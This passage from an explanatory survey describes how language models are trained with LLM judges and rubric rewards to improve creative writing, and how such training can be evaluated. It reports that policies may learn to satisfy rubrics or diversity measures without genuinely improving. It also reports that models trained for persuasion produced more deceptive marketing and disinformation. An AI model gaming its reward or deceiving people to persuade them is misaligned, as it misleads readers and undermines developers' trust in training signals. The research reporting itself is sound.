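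The judge received a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The team multiplied this reward by 1.5 for high-confidence mistakes and low-confidence correct verdicts, and by 0.5 for high-confidence correct verdicts. Training therefore concentrated on what the judge had not yet learned.

On 500 new pairs, the 32B judge agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A 32B preference reward model agreed 54.1% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing on a sample of 500.

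The team then trained a 72B policy with the new judge. On 300 prompts, people preferred its stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of comparisons and preferred Gemini's in 25.4%. Against a policy trained with the preference reward model, it won 66.8% of comparisons and lost 20.9%. Beating that policy is less impressive than beating Gemini, because the preference reward model hardly predicted the screenwriters' choices. But the 72B model had also been trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text beforehand, which may have helped it against Gemini. The story excerpts used to train with the judge had at most 2,000 characters, so the method may not work for whole stories.

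### Giving the writer the rubric

*Writer-R1* gives the policy a grading rubric with each request, and the same rubric determines the policy's reward. A 32B model creates the rubric by proposing 15 to 20 qualities that matter for the request, merging them into five to eight, and describing what earns each range of marks. For new requests, a separate 4B model writes the rubric, so the user doesn't have to supply one.

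On WritingBench, a 4B policy's score rose from 0.681 to 0.863. Reinforcement learning accounts for only about a quarter of this gain. Supervised fine-tuning on selected examples raised the score to 0.725 without rubrics and 0.816 with them, and reinforcement learning added the last 0.047. Policies trained with rubrics that the 32B model wrote in a single step scored only 0.719 after fine-tuning and 0.766 after reinforcement learning.

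The four experts also gave the trained models higher scores, up from 0.546 to 0.708 for the 4B model and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the 8B model. But Zhao and colleagues had the experts use the same criteria and scale as the model judges, so the experts' scores are stronger evidence that the texts meet those criteria than that the experts would have chosen to read them.

### Penalizing faults and adding a human story

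The rubric in *POLARIS* gives much more weight to faults than most rubrics do:

score = strengths − faults + bonus − penalty

The rubric awards up to 100 points for six strengths, such as voice and character, and deducts up to 151 for ten kinds of fault, such as cliché and unnecessary explanation. A bonus and a penalty of up to 8 points each cover anything the rubric leaves out. Rajendhran and colleagues added "overwrought language" to the faults after they saw that training for the strengths produced purple prose. Medical rubrics that mainly reward including certain things have the same problem.

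As training continues, a policy's stories may receive increasingly similar scores, which leaves little to learn from. The team therefore adds one published story to each group of five by the policy. The mean and standard deviation come from the policy's stories alone, and the human story's advantage is

advantage = 0.4 × (human story's reward − policy's mean reward) ÷ policy's standard deviation

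The multiplier rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. Suppose the policy's stories receive rewards of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, and the human story receives 0.70. With the multiplier at 0.4, the policy's best story has an advantage of +1.41 and the human story has +1.70. Training then makes both the human story and the policy's best attempts more probable.

The table shows the scores GPT-5.4 gave versions of a 9B model on this rubric. A different model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the stories during training.

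| Training | All stories | 8,000–12,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | −11.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on human stories | −60.6 | −71.2 |
| GRPO without human stories | 49.7 | 37.7 |
| GRPO with human stories | 52.1 | 44.1 |

Most of the gain came from the rubric reward. The human stories helped more with long requests, even though no training story exceeded 4,000 words. However, the team ran each version only once. Each reinforcement learning run cost less than $500.

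Two annotators read texts for 60 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. With a tie counted as half a win, the trained model won 67.5% of comparisons with its starting model (95% interval 55% to 80%) and 51.2% of those with a model three times its size. The annotators praised the trained model's voice but noticed contradictory details and found some of the prose heavy with jargon. Some overwrought language remained despite a penalty for it.

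### Refitting the grader to expert writing

Meta's team tried to correct its judges' preference for machine prose without collecting new ratings. They assumed that a published expert should outscore a model on the same task, and revised the grading until this was usually true:

1. A model writes rubrics by following a general instruction, and a judge uses them to score the expert's text and a model's text.
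2. A second model sees the gap between the scores and the cases where the expert lost. It revises the instruction to widen the gap, and is told to rely on real differences in quality instead of superficial signs of who wrote the text.
3. After several rounds, the team keeps the best instruction.

In the first trial, the team used sections from eight papers to revise the instruction and sections from five others to check it. On the second set, the experts scored 4.2 points below the model before the revision and up to 2.76 points above it afterward. The revised rubrics rewarded including only what belongs in a section.

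The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO against the new rubrics. For paper sections, they refitted the rubrics to the trained model's remaining faults, trained again, and kept a third set of rubrics for testing. The table shows scores from GPT-5.6, which was not the judge in training. Human texts are set at 10, and the score for paper sections is the lowest from the three sets of rubrics.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
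|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

The gain on Wikipedia may have been smaller because the model lacked the necessary knowledge. It received only a title and a heading, and a rubric can't supply the facts for an article.

The new rubrics also did not reliably rank experts first. On the second set for paper sections, eight of the ten models scored above 10, including the untrained Qwen model. The team had fitted those rubrics to the faults of one trained model, and other models apparently had different faults. The trained model also scored 11.3 on the first set, which it had trained on. A policy could score above the experts by writing better than they do or just by learning to satisfy the rubric.

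Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work by claiming "we've solved the AI slop problem", according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). The human evidence consists of 38 blind comparisons, all by the study's own authors. They preferred the trained model in 16 of 18 comparisons of sections written for their own papers and in 19 of 20 comparisons of story continuations.

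These results are very unlikely to be due to chance. If the readers had been guessing, they would have had less than a 1 in 1,000 probability of choosing the trained model at least 16 times out of 18. The larger limitation is that they compared the trained model only with the same model before training, so the results show an improvement but not how the writing compares with an expert's. The readers also knew which faults the training was meant to remove, and may have looked for them.

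### Keeping stories different from one another

A judge that scores stories one at a time can't detect that a policy has written the same story a hundred times. Suppose it gives ghost stories 0.75 on average and comic stories 0.74. Ghost stories will have slightly higher advantages in most groups, and over thousands of updates the comic ones may disappear. The average score would barely change, but a user who asked for ten story ideas would get only ghost stories. Damani and colleagues saw this kind of loss of variety when they trained on a judge's preference without a critic.

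Developers can also reward variety directly. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trains a classifier to decide whether two responses are essentially the same. In its simplest form, the reward is

reward = quality × (share of the other responses in the group that differ from this one)

Suppose six of eight stories are ghost stories with the same plot and a quality of 0.8, and the other two differ from them and from each other. Each ghost story differs from two of the other seven, so its reward is 0.8 × 2/7, or about 0.23. Each unusual story differs from all seven, so its reward equals its quality. One with a quality of 0.7 would get 0.7, but one with a quality of only 0.3 would still get more than the good ghost stories, so the method needs a way to keep bad stories from outscoring good ones just because they are unusual.

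*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) samples many responses to a prompt and trains the model to prefer the most unusual one above a high quality threshold over the most common one below a low threshold. The paper reports 74.6% more variety in stories, with win rates similar to standard training. DPWriter encourages the policy to produce varied plans before it starts writing.

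These methods depend on how they measure difference. If the measure counts unusual words, a policy can score well by changing the names and setting while keeping the plot. To judge variety properly, someone has to read many stories from the same model, and none of the human evaluations above report this.

### Persuasion, where the outcome can be measured

Researchers can ask people how strongly they agree with a statement before and after reading a persuasive text. The change in agreement gives a reward based on real people's responses instead of a judge's opinion of the prose.

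In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg and colleagues studied political persuasion with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. For some models, they trained a reward model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would be most persuasive. At each turn, the language model wrote several candidate replies and the reward model selected one. This doesn't change the language model's parameters, but it shows what training on the same reward would favor.

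Training models to persuade raised their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructing them how to persuade raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring the message to the individual and using a larger model had much smaller effects. The most persuasive conversations were dense with factual claims. Researchers checked 466,769 of these claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

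In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned 8B models on the messages that simulated audiences preferred. Language models played the customers, voters and social media users who chose between competing messages. The table shows the largest effects that the paper highlights.

| Setting | Gain with the audience | Change in content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
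| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

These changes appeared even though the models were instructed to be truthful. Because the audiences were language models, the study can't establish how real customers or voters would respond. The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is stronger on this point, and it found the same conflict between persuasion and accuracy.

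The reward in these studies measured what it was meant to, but people also want persuasive texts to be true. A developer could lower the reward for false claims, as Baichuan did for medical answers, though the penalty would only cover claims a fact checker can assess. An argument can also mislead by leaving out the strongest evidence on the other side.

### Having experienced readers judge whole stories

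The table lists the human comparisons between each trained model and its starting point.

| Study | Readers | Result for the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba: Li and colleagues | Annotators, 300 prompts | Won 72.4%, lost 17.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 8B model | Four experts using a set scale | 0.741, up from 0.592 |
| Rajendhran and colleagues | Two annotators, 60 prompts | Won 67.5%, counting ties as half |
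| Meta: Li and colleagues, papers | Authors of the papers, 18 comparisons | Won 16, lost 2 |
| Meta: Li and colleagues, stories | Authors of the study, 20 comparisons | Won 19, lost 1 |

These results, along with readers' preference for the trained model's stories in the study by Motwani and colleagues, are fairly good evidence that training with a judge can improve a small model's writing. However, none of the comparisons included a professional's work, and few of the readers were experienced writers judging freely.

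In a stronger test, fiction editors and other experienced readers would read complete stories of about 10,000 words, comparing two for each prompt without knowing their sources. The stories would come from the starting model, several stages of its training, and published authors whose work the readers don't know. Before seeing any list of criteria, the readers would say which story they would rather have finished reading. They could then mark the passages that bothered them, as expert writers did for news articles in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025).

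At 250 words a minute, each story takes 40 minutes to read. Two hundred pairs, enough to detect a 60–40 preference, would take about 270 hours, or 530 hours with two readers for each pair. Experienced readers also disagree about taste, so the study might need several times as many pairs. The study would be expensive for a university team but would cost far less than training a frontier model.

As in the proposed test with doctors, the judge remains reliable only if the editors' preference for later versions of the model keeps rising with the judge's score. Each editor should also read ten stories in a row from the same version, because training may have left the model with a single plot that seems fresh to someone who reads only one story.
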